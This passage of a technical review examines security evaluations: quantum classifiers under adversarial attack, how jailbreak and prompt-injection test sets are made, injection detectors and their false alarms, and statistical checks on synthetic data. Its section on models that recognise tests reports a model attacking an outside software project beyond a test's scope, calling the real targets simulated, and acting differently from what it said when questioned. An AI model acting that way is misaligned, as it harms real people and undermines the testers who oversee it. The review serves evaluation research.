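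Maußner and Reers shrank the pictures to 8 by 8 pixels and kept 200 for training and 50 for testing. (They also describe two of the four classes differently, as a cross and a slash.) They trained a four-qubit classifier under each noise model and attacked it with ten steps of projected gradient descent, changing each pixel by up to 0.1. Each step was 0.01, so a pixel could reach the limit only if all ten steps moved it in the same direction, and a longer attack might have found more errors.

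| Simulated device | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, after retraining with 10% attacked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakarta | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Lima | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Guadalupe | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| No noise | 0.98 | 0.48 | not reported |

All three noisy classifiers did worse under attack than the noise-free one, so the noise did not protect them. Jakarta's noise also appears much more dangerous than Guadalupe's, though the results may not justify that conclusion.

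The paper's second table undermines that conclusion. It lists the undefended accuracy of five training methods on Guadalupe, which ranges from 0.14 to 0.44. Some of the methods change the classifier, so their undefended scores could reasonably differ. But two rows differ only in how many attacked examples were used in later retraining, which can't affect accuracy measured before that retraining. Those rows show 0.40 and 0.14, or 20 and 7 correct pictures out of 50.

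The two Guadalupe results, 0.40 and 0.14, come from the same method but differ by 26 percentage points, almost as much as the 28-point gap between Guadalupe and Jakarta. If 0.14 is as typical of Guadalupe as 0.40, the two devices are practically tied. The most likely explanation is that separate training runs produced classifiers of very different robustness, although an undocumented change in the set-up could also have caused the difference. Either way, these figures are not enough to rank the devices, and they are only weak evidence that noise lowers undefended accuracy.

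The best defence had a clearer benefit. When Maußner and Reers added an equal number of attacked examples to the clean ones, accuracy under attack on Guadalupe rose to 0.84, well above both undefended figures. Some of the gain over the 10% version may come from doubling the training set, since the 10% version replaced clean examples instead of adding to them.

Without noise, the same defence reached 0.92. Maußner and Reers conclude that hardware noise limits how much the defence can recover, but the difference is only four pictures out of 50, with 42 correct with noise and 46 without. Their 95% confidence interval for the noisy result runs from about 0.74 to 0.94, which includes 0.92. The interval accounts only for the random choice of the 50 test pictures, not for differences between training runs, and they report no repeated runs. Training ten classifiers per device from different random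 starting points would show how much of the variation comes from the devices.

### Robustness on a 20-qubit processor

Zhang and colleagues attacked classifiers on real hardware, using 20 qubits of a 72-qubit superconducting chip. In one task, their classifier told handwritten Qs from Ts with 96% accuracy on test pictures. The other task used synthetic quantum data. They prepared a standard entangled chain of qubits, rotated the qubits by an angle α, and labelled the state by whether α was above or below π/2. Accuracy on this task was 100%.

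The synthetic angles came only from 0 to 3π/8 and 5π/8 to π, leaving out the middle quarter of the possible angles, where a small rotation would carry a state across the boundary. Zhang and colleagues found the classifier more robust on the quantum data than on the letters. They attribute this to the physical meaning of quantum states, but the missing borderline cases may be part of the reason.

Gradients are expensive on quantum hardware because each one requires many runs of the circuit. The attack on the letters therefore changed only the 15% of pixels with the largest average gradients, which accounted for about 90% of the total. For ten inputs per task, Zhang and colleagues compared the attack with a theoretical minimum. If the two classes have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the label can't change until the state has moved by at least

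½ (√p₁ − √p₂)²

where the distance is 1 minus the fidelity, a measure of how alike two states are. The successful attacks exceeded this minimum by only about 0.003 on average, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that the attack was nearly optimal.

But they measured the distance at the output qubit, not at the input. An attack that turns the output qubit straight towards the boundary will come close to the minimum distance, however much it changes the picture. The small gap confirms the theory for the output qubit, but a smaller change to the input might also have worked.

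Zhang and colleagues also report that their quantum classifier was over 64 times as robust as an ordinary neural network of similar size, and they attribute this to hardware noise. Their robustness score is based on the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct class. The sensitivity S is the drop in log-odds that an attack causes, divided by the size of the attack, and the score is the average of 1/(1 + eˢ).

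Uniform noise raises this score without making the classifier harder to fool. Suppose an attack of size 0.5 lowers the correct class's probability from 0.9 to 0.5, the point at which the label changes. Then S = ln 9 / 0.5 ≈ 4.4, and the score is 0.012. Depolarising noise of strength 0.5 would reduce the starting probability to 0.7 and leave the end point at 0.5. S drops to about 1.7 and the score rises to 0.155, nearly 13 times as high, although the same attack still succeeds. Zhang and colleagues assume this uniform depolarising noise when they derive the benefit. They prove that the output becomes less sensitive, but not that an attacker needs a larger change. They acknowledge that the effect is a form of gradient masking and that more noise would eventually destroy accuracy.

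Zhang and colleagues' comparison with simulation doesn't isolate the effect of noise either. They contrast scores of 0.040 to 0.105 for noise-free simulated quantum classifiers with about 0.33 on the hardware, but the hardware figure comes from a classifier after adversarial training. With ordinary training, the hardware classifier scored 0.0089 on the letters, lower than every simulated one. That lower score doesn't show that noise reduced robustness, because the simulated circuits had only three qubits and used smaller pictures.

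The results for ordinary neural networks are another reason for doubt. The 64-fold advantage implies a score of roughly 0.0001 for a network with 167 parameters, but in the simulation study, a network with the same number of parameters scored 0.075, over 500 times as high. Neither network had any quantum noise, so something else in the training or the attack must be able to change the score by far more than a factor of 64.

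On unattacked inputs, results from hardware and simulation can be fairly close. Tscharke and colleagues ran their anomaly detector on a 27-qubit IBM machine, where its average AUC was 0.04 lower than in noise-free simulation and it scored lower on eight of eleven datasets. But they tested attacks only in simulation. To learn whether simulated noise predicts robustness on hardware, researchers would have to run the same trained classifier on the same attacked inputs three ways: on a device, in simulation with a noise model copied from that device, and in simulation without noise. None of these studies made that comparison.

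## Attack prompts written for testing language models

Security tests of language models use two main kinds of hostile text. A harmful request asks the model for something it should refuse, such as help with a crime. An injected instruction sits in material the model reads while working for someone, such as an email or a web page, and tells the model to do something that person did not ask for. Researchers use both to test whether models resist attacks and to test detectors, which are separate classifiers that flag malicious prompts. Real attacks are hard to collect in bulk, so people or language models write most of the test prompts.

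### How researchers make the prompts

AdvBench, a popular set of 520 harmful requests introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), is largely machine-written. Its creators wrote 50 requests by hand. In each round, they showed five of these, chosen at random, to a language model without the usual safety training and asked it for ten new ones. Every round drew on the same 50 examples, which may be why the results are repetitive. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), Souly, Lu and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions, almost 5% of the set.

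Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, relied more on people. They had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of four AI companies, then wrote 510 requests by hand, using the summary as a guide. The requests cover seven subjects, such as cybercrime and misinformation, and take four forms: 200 plain requests, 100 requests for copyrighted material, 100 with background text and 110 with an image. The range is wider than in earlier sets, but the subjects are those that companies forbid, which may not be those that attackers care about most. Mazeika and colleagues also modelled the plain requests on earlier sets, including AdvBench.

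Many sets fall in between. For *SocialHarmBench* (2025), researchers chose the topics from documented historical events, and GPT-4o wrote templates in a few fixed styles. The researchers deliberately left out requests that could be innocent or malicious, which makes the answers easier to score but removes the cases that a model in use would find hardest to judge.

Bad prompts can distort a score in several ways. Souly and colleagues found prompts that models answer without any attack, so every attack gets credit for them. Others have no answer, such as a request to diagnose cancer from symptoms that the prompt never lists. A model may stop refusing such a prompt and still give the attacker nothing useful, yet many tests count this as a success. On a scale from 0 to 1, a scoring method that only looked for refusal phrases rated attacks 0.48 higher on average than human judges did. One of the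 unanswerable requests came from a handwritten set, so writing prompts by hand doesn't guarantee better ones. Repetition can also distort a score by giving one topic too much weight. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, found that thinning out over-represented topics substantially changed scores on some ordinary benchmarks.

An attack prompt's wording can also reveal that it is an attack. *Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that AdvBench and HarmBench contain unusually many openly incriminating words, which real wrongdoers would rarely use.

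Researchers often use scripts to write injected instructions. The generator in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) assembles each instruction from five pools of interchangeable parts, and *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) includes a script-built set of 80 samples. The same phrases then recur throughout the data. Harmless examples often come from a different source, such as the archived office emails of the energy company Enron. If all the emails are harmless and all the machine-written text is hostile, writing style is a hidden bias, because it predicts the label only because of how the sources were chosen.

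Researchers who reuse a prompt set can lose track of how it was made. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of 13 prompt collections, describes AdvBench as hand-curated, although its prompts are synthetic. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) sets out to avoid synthetic prompts, partly to keep researchers' assumptions about attacks out of the data, but includes AdvBench in its main pool.

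### Two benchmarks compared with ordinary use

In July 2026, Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It first turned each prompt into a list of numbers in two ways.

The first, TF-IDF, gives every word a weight:

weight = (occurrences in the prompt) × ln(number of prompts / number of prompts containing the word)

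In a collection of 10,000 prompts, a word found in half of them has a weight of about 0.7 per occurrence, while a word found in only ten has a weight of about 6.9, so two prompts are similar if they share rare words. The second method uses a small neural network to turn each sentence into a list of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, even when their words differ. The usual way to compare two such lists is cosine similarity, which Flood and colleagues applied to network flows.

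Prompts within the benchmarks had a similarity to one another of 0.18 by TF-IDF and 0.19 by the neural method. Their similarity to the real queries was less than a third as high, at 0.057 and 0.055. Since the two methods agree, the gap does not come only from differences in vocabulary.

It is less clear how much of the gap comes from the benchmarks being unusual. Ordinary queries cover so many subjects that two picked at random might also score around 0.055, in which case the low figure would mostly reflect the variety of real use. Kaur concludes that the two benchmarks occupy a narrow and partly redundant region, but by two other measures they are about as far from each other as from the real queries, which suggests two separate narrow regions more than a single shared one.

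Kaur notes that LMSYS-Chat-1M represents ordinary use, whereas a deployed model also receives deliberate attacks. A benchmark of attacks could differ greatly from everyday queries and still closely resemble real attacks, as its makers intend, so the gap does not show that AdvBench and HarmBench are far from real attacks. Testing whether they are would take a large collection of real attack traffic, and Kaur knows of none that is public.

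Resemblance among prompts reduces how much a test can establish, even without a comparison to real use. If a model refuses all 520 AdvBench prompts, and the prompts are independent, its true rate of harmful answers is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. If the prompts instead come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, as in one of Kaur's examples, the formula given earlier for flows from the same campaign makes the 520 prompts equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 2%. The correlation is an assumption, and Kaur treats this kind of adjustment as an approximation.

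### Detectors tested on unfamiliar sources

A detector can look perfect when its training and test prompts share templates. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports a detector that scored 100% on a random tenth of the data held back for testing. About 70% of those prompts had the same first 50 characters as a training prompt. When the researchers kept three types of attack out of training, accuracy fell to 75.5%.

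In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested detectors of malicious prompts on 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The detectors were linear classifiers applied to a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. Fomin trained a detector on all but one dataset, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset, treating two closely related ones as one.

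With ordinary random splits, the detector for Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, had an AUC of 0.996. On the missing datasets, the combined AUC was 0.912. In other words, the share of pairs in which a harmless prompt looks more suspicious than a malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Detectors for three other models lost between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points. Six of the datasets have official test sets, which allow a direct comparison:

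| Dataset | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav (half malicious) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (all malicious) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (40% malicious) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (all harmless) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset (37% malicious) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (30% malicious) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

Hidden bias could explain the gap, but the evidence is mixed, so Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause it. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so anything that identifies the dataset also gives away the label. A second classifier, using features extracted from the activations, identified the source of a prompt with 96.6% accuracy. But the gap also appeared in datasets with both classes, where it averaged 12.5 points across five of them. Removing the 14 features that Fomin had identified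 as shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them.

Part of the drop in AUC may not come from artefacts. According to *Confidently Wrong* (2026), the standard datasets cover different kinds of attack, with direct injections in one and instructions embedded in documents in another. Leaving out a dataset can therefore remove a kind of attack as well as a source. The combined AUC also compares scores from 17 separately trained detectors as if they were on the same scale. Fomin found that the best alarm threshold varies widely between detectors, so differences in scale could lower the combined AUC even if each detector ranked its own prompts well.

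Training on one benchmark can prepare a detector poorly for a related one. Fomin's detector caught 90.8% of AdvBench prompts when AdvBench was left out of training, but only 42.8% of HarmBench prompts when HarmBench was left out, even though the training data then included AdvBench. HarmBench's requests for copyrighted material may explain some of the difference, since they need not look like attacks.

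In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), a detector called AdvGuard caught 99.98% of attacks from families absent from its training data, with no false alarms. However, the harmless prompts in training and testing came from the same pool, so a detector that had learned to recognise that pool and flag everything else would have done equally well. AdvGuard may be able to recognise new attacks, but a better test would also use harmless prompts from a source absent from its training data.

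*Defusing Explosive Prompts* tests unseen attacks with stricter control of wording, splitting all five pools of parts so that test attacks used only parts missing from training. The researchers repeated this ten times. When they placed the attacks inside host documents, the detector caught 88.0% of them and raised false alarms on 4.7% of harmless documents. On attack text without a host document, its AUC was 0.9999, but the researchers warn against treating this as a deployment figure because a shortcut could produce it. The harmless emails again came from one archive, so this test varies the attacks more than the ordinary text around them.

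### False alarms on harmless text

A detector may learn to flag a certain word instead of the attack itself if that word is common in attacks and rare in the harmless training examples. *InjecGuard* (2024) calls the resulting false alarms over-defence. In one test, two well-known detectors both labelled a harmless sentence malicious when it contained "ignore", a word common in injected instructions. To measure the problem, the paper introduces NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts that each contain one, two or three such trigger words.

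*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several newer detectors on it, including its own LLaDA-Guard:

| Detector | False alarms with one trigger word | False alarms with three trigger words |
|---|---|---|
| Granite | 1.77% | 10.62% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 3.54% |
| WildGuard | 0.88% | 2.65% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% |

Each group has 113 prompts, so the increase for Granite is from 2 false alarms to 12. Qwen3Guard went from 0 to 4 and WildGuard from 1 to 3, and these increases could easily be chance. A detector that never raised an alarm would score zero, so a score of zero is not enough to recommend a detector without testing it on attacks too.

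Fomin's results for two ready-made detectors show why both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate matter. ProtectAI's detector raised false alarms on 4.2% of harmless prompts but caught only 8% of instructions hidden in other material. Deepset's detector caught 99.8% of malicious prompts but also flagged 82.4% of the harmless ones.

Because NotInject's makers packed it with trigger words, it does not measure how often a detector would raise false alarms in ordinary use. No single collection of harmless text does. When Fomin left out each harmless dataset in turn, the detector wrongly flagged 0.4% of Dolly, a set of everyday questions and instructions, and 17.4% of the Enron emails. A test on Dolly would therefore badly mislead a company that wanted to screen its email.

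### Models that recognise a test

A language model may recognise an artificial test and behave differently because of it. No network flow or photograph can cause this problem in an ordinary classifier, which applies the same fixed rule to every input and has no notion of being tested. Suppose a model recognises a share r of test runs. Let b₁ be its rate of bad behaviour when it recognises a test and b₂ its rate when it takes the situation to be real. Then

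measured rate = r · b₁ + (1 − r) · b₂

Suppose a model identifies 80% of test prompts as tests (r = 0.8) and misbehaves on 1% of those prompts (b₁) and 10% of the rest (b₂). The measured rate of misbehavior is then 2.8%, but the rate in real use is 10%, assuming the model never mistakes real use for a test. The error can also go the other way, because a model that treats the people in a scenario as invented may be less careful with them. If b₁ and b₂ are swapped, the measured rate is 8.2% and the true rate is 1%.

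Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use better than chance. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes in a review of this work that the best model still did worse than a simple human baseline. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses categories from Needham and colleagues for the cues that can reveal a test. Two of these cues, rigid formatting (such as multiple-choice questions) and memory of a well-known benchmark, are artefacts of how people make tests.

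Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it recognizes a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a linear classifier used the activations of six models to separate test prompts from prompts in real use, with an AUC above 0.7. A difference in style between the two sets of prompts could produce the same result, since Fomin's classifier could identify the source of almost any prompt from a model's activations. The result also doesn't show that the models use the information the classifier detected.

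Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study that separates recognising a test from acting on that recognition, and another in which models' statements about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites an experiment in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and removing that reasoning could increase such actions.

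In July 2026, a model made the opposite mistake and described real people as part of a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had access to the live internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into an outside software project and wrote in its reasoning that the people it was targeting were simulated. AISI (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm.

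The institute's October report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), compared the model's answers about an attack with its actions. The researchers took the model's summary of its work just before the attack and added evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either asked the model about the situation or let it continue the task with simulated responses, so that nobody could be harmed. When asked, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope after about four additions on average. When it continued the task, it still attacked in every observed run, even with 16 additions. It attacked in 3 of 25 runs when the summary included an explicit instruction not to.

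A tester who had only asked questions would therefore have badly misjudged the model. Its claims that people were simulated are also doubtful evidence of what it had recognised. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it often supported these claims with invalid arguments, and that all the clearly invalid ones favoured the conclusion that let it carry on. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because of a file that human users of AI coding tools also keep. The researchers call this a form of motivated reasoning, though they say their evidence about its cause in training is indirect.

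They also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs. In only 2% of runs, its reasoning mentioned that the exercise might be an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it would respect its limits. When the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers said it was such a test. Neither figure directly measures what affected its behaviour, because a model may leave a suspicion out of its written reasoning, and asking about the purpose of an exercise may prompt a suspicion the model did not have before.

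Newer Anthropic models attacked much less often. Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, and Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% of runs. But these models also suspected an alignment test more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but it stated in 89% of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so it might have acted differently on a real network.

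Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model writes that its surroundings are simulated. The July incident is a good reason to do so, because Mythos 5 wrote that real people were simulated.

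## Statistical comparison of synthetic and real data

Fomin's classifier identified the source of a prompt from a model's activations. It was in effect a statistical test, because a classifier can only tell two datasets apart if they differ. Researchers can compare synthetic and real data in several ways, but each misses some kinds of difference, which may include the cue that a detector learns or an attacker exploits.

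Most of these comparisons are two-sample tests, and *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes the standard procedure. The tester assumes that both samples come from the same distribution and chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms, usually 5%. The tester then computes a number that summarises the difference between the samples, along with the p-value, which is the chance of a number at least that large if the assumption is true. A p-value below the chosen rate counts as evidence of a difference. The test can report a difference that doesn't exist or miss one that does.

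### One feature at a time

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic compares the two datasets on a single feature. For each value x, let F(x) be the share of real records at or below x and G(x) the share of synthetic ones. Then

KS = largest value of |F(x) − G(x)| over all x

A Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic of 0 means that the two samples match, and 1 means that they are completely separate. With 1,000 records in each sample, a KS above about 0.06 is significant at the 5% level. With a million in each, the threshold drops to about 0.002, so even trivial differences become significant. A tester who compares 78 features separately at this level should also expect about four false alarms, even if both datasets come from the same distribution.

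KS is poor at detecting narrow spikes. Suppose floods make up 2% of both datasets, and the synthetic floods all receive replies of 11,595 bytes while the real ones receive replies of many sizes. If everything else matches, the KS statistic for reply size can't exceed 0.02. A test on 1,000 records from each dataset would probably find no significant difference, even though the reply size identifies every synthetic flood. KS also can't detect a wrong relation between two features, because it compares one feature at a time.

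### All features together

A simple way to compare whole records is to compare the averages of the features and the covariances between them. *Bridging the Smart City Cybersecurity Data Gap Through AI-Driven Synthetic Dataset Generation* (2026) describes a measure of this type for network traffic, the Fréchet Traffic Distance, which treats both datasets as Gaussian. The general formula for two Gaussian distributions is

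distance² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

where μ is the list of averages, Σ is the table of variances and covariances, and tr adds up the diagonal of a table. The distance is zero whenever the averages and covariances agree, whatever else differs. A feature that is always +1 or −1, with equal probability, has the same mean and variance as a standard bell curve, so a generator could replace one with the other and still get a perfect score.

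Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such differences. It uses a similarity score k, which is 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

k(x, y) = exp( −‖x − y‖² / 2σ² )

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two randomly chosen real records, y and y′ are two synthetic ones, and E is the average over such choices. The formula adds the average similarity within each dataset and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. If the distributions are identical, all three averages are equal and MMD is 0. To check whether a measured value could be due to chance, the tester pools the records, divides them at random into two new groups, recomputes MMD, and repeats this several hundred times.

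This version of MMD would detect any difference given unlimited data, but in a limited sample, other features can mask a difference in one feature. Suppose σ = 1 and the records also contain ten independent features that follow the same standard bell curve in both datasets. These ten features reduce MMD² to 1/243 of its value but reduce its random variation only to about 1/24, so the difference becomes about ten times harder to detect. A larger σ reduces this effect but makes MMD less sensitive to fine detail.

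### Telling the datasets apart with a classifier

In a classifier two-sample test, the tester mixes real and synthetic records, trains a classifier on part of the mixture to tell them apart, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the two distributions are the same, the accuracy should be close to chance.

Suppose a classifier is right 53% of the time on 1,000 held-out records, half of each kind. Guessing gives an average accuracy of 50% with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.58 percentage points. The result is therefore

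z = (0.53 − 0.50) / 0.0158 ≈ 1.9

standard deviations above chance. Guessing would do this well about 3% of the time, so the tester has moderate evidence of a difference. The same 53% would mean little on 200 records (z ≈ 0.8) and would be overwhelming on 10,000 (z = 6).

A classifier's accuracy at telling synthetic from real data also indicates how much the datasets differ. The best possible classifier has an accuracy of ½ + ½D, where D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the datasets in the probability of any event. An accuracy of 53% therefore suggests that D is at least 6%.

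That relation also shows how a comparison of whole datasets can miss a serious fault. Suppose attacks make up 1% of both datasets, the harmless records match perfectly, and every synthetic attack has a value that no real record has. Then D is only 1%, and the best possible classifier would be right 50.5% of the time on all records but 100% of the time on attacks alone. Using all records, the tester would need about 62,000 held-out records for an 80% chance of detecting the fault.

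*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) lists two other weaknesses. The test can't use all the data to measure the difference, because some is needed for training. Accuracy also records only whether each answer is right or wrong, which makes the test less sensitive.

If a classifier trained to distinguish synthetic from real records does no better than chance, the datasets may be the same, the sample may be too small, or the classifier may be unable to learn the difference. An accuracy of 50% on 1,000 records rules out, with 95% confidence, a true accuracy above about 52.6%, but only for that classifier and the features it received. If the classifier does better than chance, the difference it found may not affect security.

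In *Machine Learning for Network Attacks Classification and Statistical Evaluation of Adversarial Learning*, Zarkadis and Douligeris (2026) ran many of these tests on the same generated traffic. They trained eleven generators on about 170,000 records combined from four intrusion datasets, including CIC-IDS2017 and UNSW-NB15, and examined four of the generators closely. The quality score below averages how well the synthetic data match the real data on single features and on correlations. In the last two rows, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

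| Test | Neural network | Boosted trees | Language model | Neural network with privacy protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality score | 98.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 65.0% |
| Means, p-value | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Covariances, p-value | 0.002 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| MMD, p-value | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Logistic regression, AUC | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Random forest, AUC | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

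For the generator with privacy protection, the tests of means and covariances found no significant difference, yet a random forest distinguished its output from real data perfectly. For the boosted trees and the language model, every p-value was high, but the forest still did clearly better than chance. Logistic regression, which can only add up the effects of separate features, found almost nothing in three of the four cases. A tester using only logistic regression would have concluded that the synthetic and real data were nearly indistinguishable.

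Zarkadis and Douligeris mistakenly treat p-values above 0.05 as evidence that the synthetic and real data do not differ, because a high p-value may only mean that the test is weak. A row of p-values at 0.99 or above is also odd, since p-values for independent samples from a single distribution spread evenly between 0 and 1. Values this high can arise when a generator follows its training records too closely. The researchers found signs of this in the first three generators, whose synthetic records lay closer to the training data than to the test data. For the fourth generator, a weak test is the more likely explanation.

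### A fault that most checks miss

A dataset can pass most of these checks and still be useless for a security test. In a small example, half of the records are attacks, and each record has a yes-or-no feature. In the synthetic data, the value is yes for every attack and no for every harmless record. In the real data, the feature is unrelated to the label.

| Feature and label | Synthetic data | Real data |
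|---|---|---|
| Yes, attack | 50% | 25% |
| Yes, harmless | 0% | 25% |
| No, attack | 0% | 25% |
| No, harmless | 50% | 25% |

The feature is evenly split in both datasets, and so is the label, so every single-feature test passes. MMD and the classifier test also pass if the tester leaves out the label, because without it there is no difference to find. (If other features help predict the label, this feature will be correlated with them in the synthetic data only, and a pooled test has some chance of noticing.)

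Adding the label as another column helps only if the classifier can model how the two columns interact. A random forest could learn to guess "synthetic" whenever feature and label agree, which is right 75% of the time. Logistic regression on the two separate columns would do no better than chance, because neither column on its own differs between the datasets.

A test within each class easily detects the fault. All the synthetic attacks have the value yes, but only half of the real ones do. Even in a sample of 20 real attacks, the chance that all of them have the value yes is about one in a million. Testers should therefore run every comparison separately for attacks and for harmless records, since hidden bias is also defined separately for each class.

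A detector that relies on this feature is always right on the synthetic data and right half the time on the real data. An attacker who can change the value from yes to no avoids detection. Yet the fault barely lowers a similarity score averaged over all pairs of columns. If the records have 80 features and a label, there are 3,240 pairs. A common score for each pair is 1 minus half the sum of the absolute differences between the synthetic and real frequency tables, which gives 0.5 for this feature and the label. If every other pair matches perfectly, the average score is 0.9998.

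An average gives every pair the same weight, so it can hide the one pair in 3,240 that is wrong. Training and attacks can both single out that pair, because a detector gives the most weight to whatever separates the classes best in its training data, and an attacker looks for whatever the detector relies on most. The score of 0.86 that Moreno R. and colleagues reported for pairs of census columns is also an average, so it doesn't show whether the errors are spread evenly or concentrated in a few pairs.

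### Fidelity and diversity scores

Another group of measures scores fidelity and diversity separately, because a generator can fail at either one. Fidelity is how realistic the synthetic records are, and diversity is how much of the real data's variety they cover. A generator that produces the same realistic flood attack a million times has high fidelity but very low diversity.

Most of these scores draw a ball around each real record that just reaches its k-th nearest real neighbour. An early fidelity score, improved precision, is the share of synthetic records that fall inside at least one ball. An outlier spoils it, because a real record far from all the others has an enormous ball, and implausible synthetic records inside that ball count as realistic. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, found that such scores could even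 fail to recognise two identical distributions. They proposed two replacements:

- density = average number of balls that contain a synthetic record, divided by k
- coverage = share of real records whose ball contains at least one synthetic record

The replacements have faults too, according to Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, who argue that all current fidelity and diversity measures are flawed. They put six measures of each kind through a set of simple checks on artificial distributions where the right answer is known. All twelve responded correctly when two bell curves moved apart. But none passed every check, and many failed at something basic:

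- None reliably detected a large difference in one feature among many identical ones.
- None reliably distinguished whole numbers from continuous values, though mostly when the rounding was very fine.
- All of them changed with the size of the dataset, many even at around 10,000 records.
- Density, which should be close to 1 for a good generator, rose to about 200 in some cases where the distributions differed.

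The first failure matters most for hidden bias. These measures add up differences over all features, so ordinary variation can hide a large shift in one of them. With 80 independent features, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance between two random records averages 160 and typically varies by about 25. Shifting one feature by three standard deviations, which is enough for a detector to exploit, adds only 9 to that average. The second failure could also matter, for example if a script rounds its delays and real machines do not.

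Räisä and colleagues conclude that no current measure can show whether a generator is good in absolute terms. They recommend using the measures only to compare generators, and only after considering which failures are likely to matter for the data. They advise against using the "improved precision" measure and two others if outliers are a concern. If several measures seem suitable, researchers should compute them all and check whether they agree.

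They answer the objection that tests on toy distributions reveal little about real data by arguing that a measure that fails in simple cases is unlikely to work in complicated ones. They also accept that an imperfect measure can be useful. That seems right for choosing between generators, but a security tester usually has one dataset and needs to know whether it is good enough, and these measures don't support that absolute judgement.

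*Synthetic Network Packet Generation through Statistical Learning and Genetic Algorithms* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why fidelity tests should be paired with diversity tests. The researchers generated 1,000 records for each of 12 traffic classes, including one with only five real examples, and discarded any record that two anomaly detectors rejected. Every class passed the study's fidelity test, which required separately trained detectors to flag fewer than 30% of its records. But anomaly detectors accept records near the centre of a class, so a generator that repeated the average record 1,000 times could also pass. The faster of the study's two methods stays close to the centre, and Raj and colleagues acknowledge that its output varies little within a class. They did not test whether adding these records improves a detector.

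### Training on synthetic data and testing on real data

To judge how useful a generator is, many researchers train one classifier on real data and another on synthetic data, then test both on real records that neither has seen. If the scores are close, the synthetic data contain most of the information the classifier needs.

*Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* reports a statistical comparison of synthetic and real data for three datasets. The classifier was a set of boosted decision trees, and the F1 score is the average of the scores for attacks and harmless traffic.

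| Original dataset | Average KS per feature | Accuracy, trained on originals | Accuracy, trained on synthetic data | F1, trained on originals | F1, trained on synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| Kitsune | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.96 | 0.24 |

The "real" data in the CIC-IDS2017 comparison are the output of scripts on a test bed, with the errors and cues described earlier. The high score of 0.96 therefore shows that the generator preserved what a classifier needs to recognise those scripts, but not that the synthetic data resemble traffic from a working network. A generator can also score higher by copying artefacts. If reply size identifies the floods in the original data, a generator that reproduces this cue will score better than one that replaces it with realistic variety.

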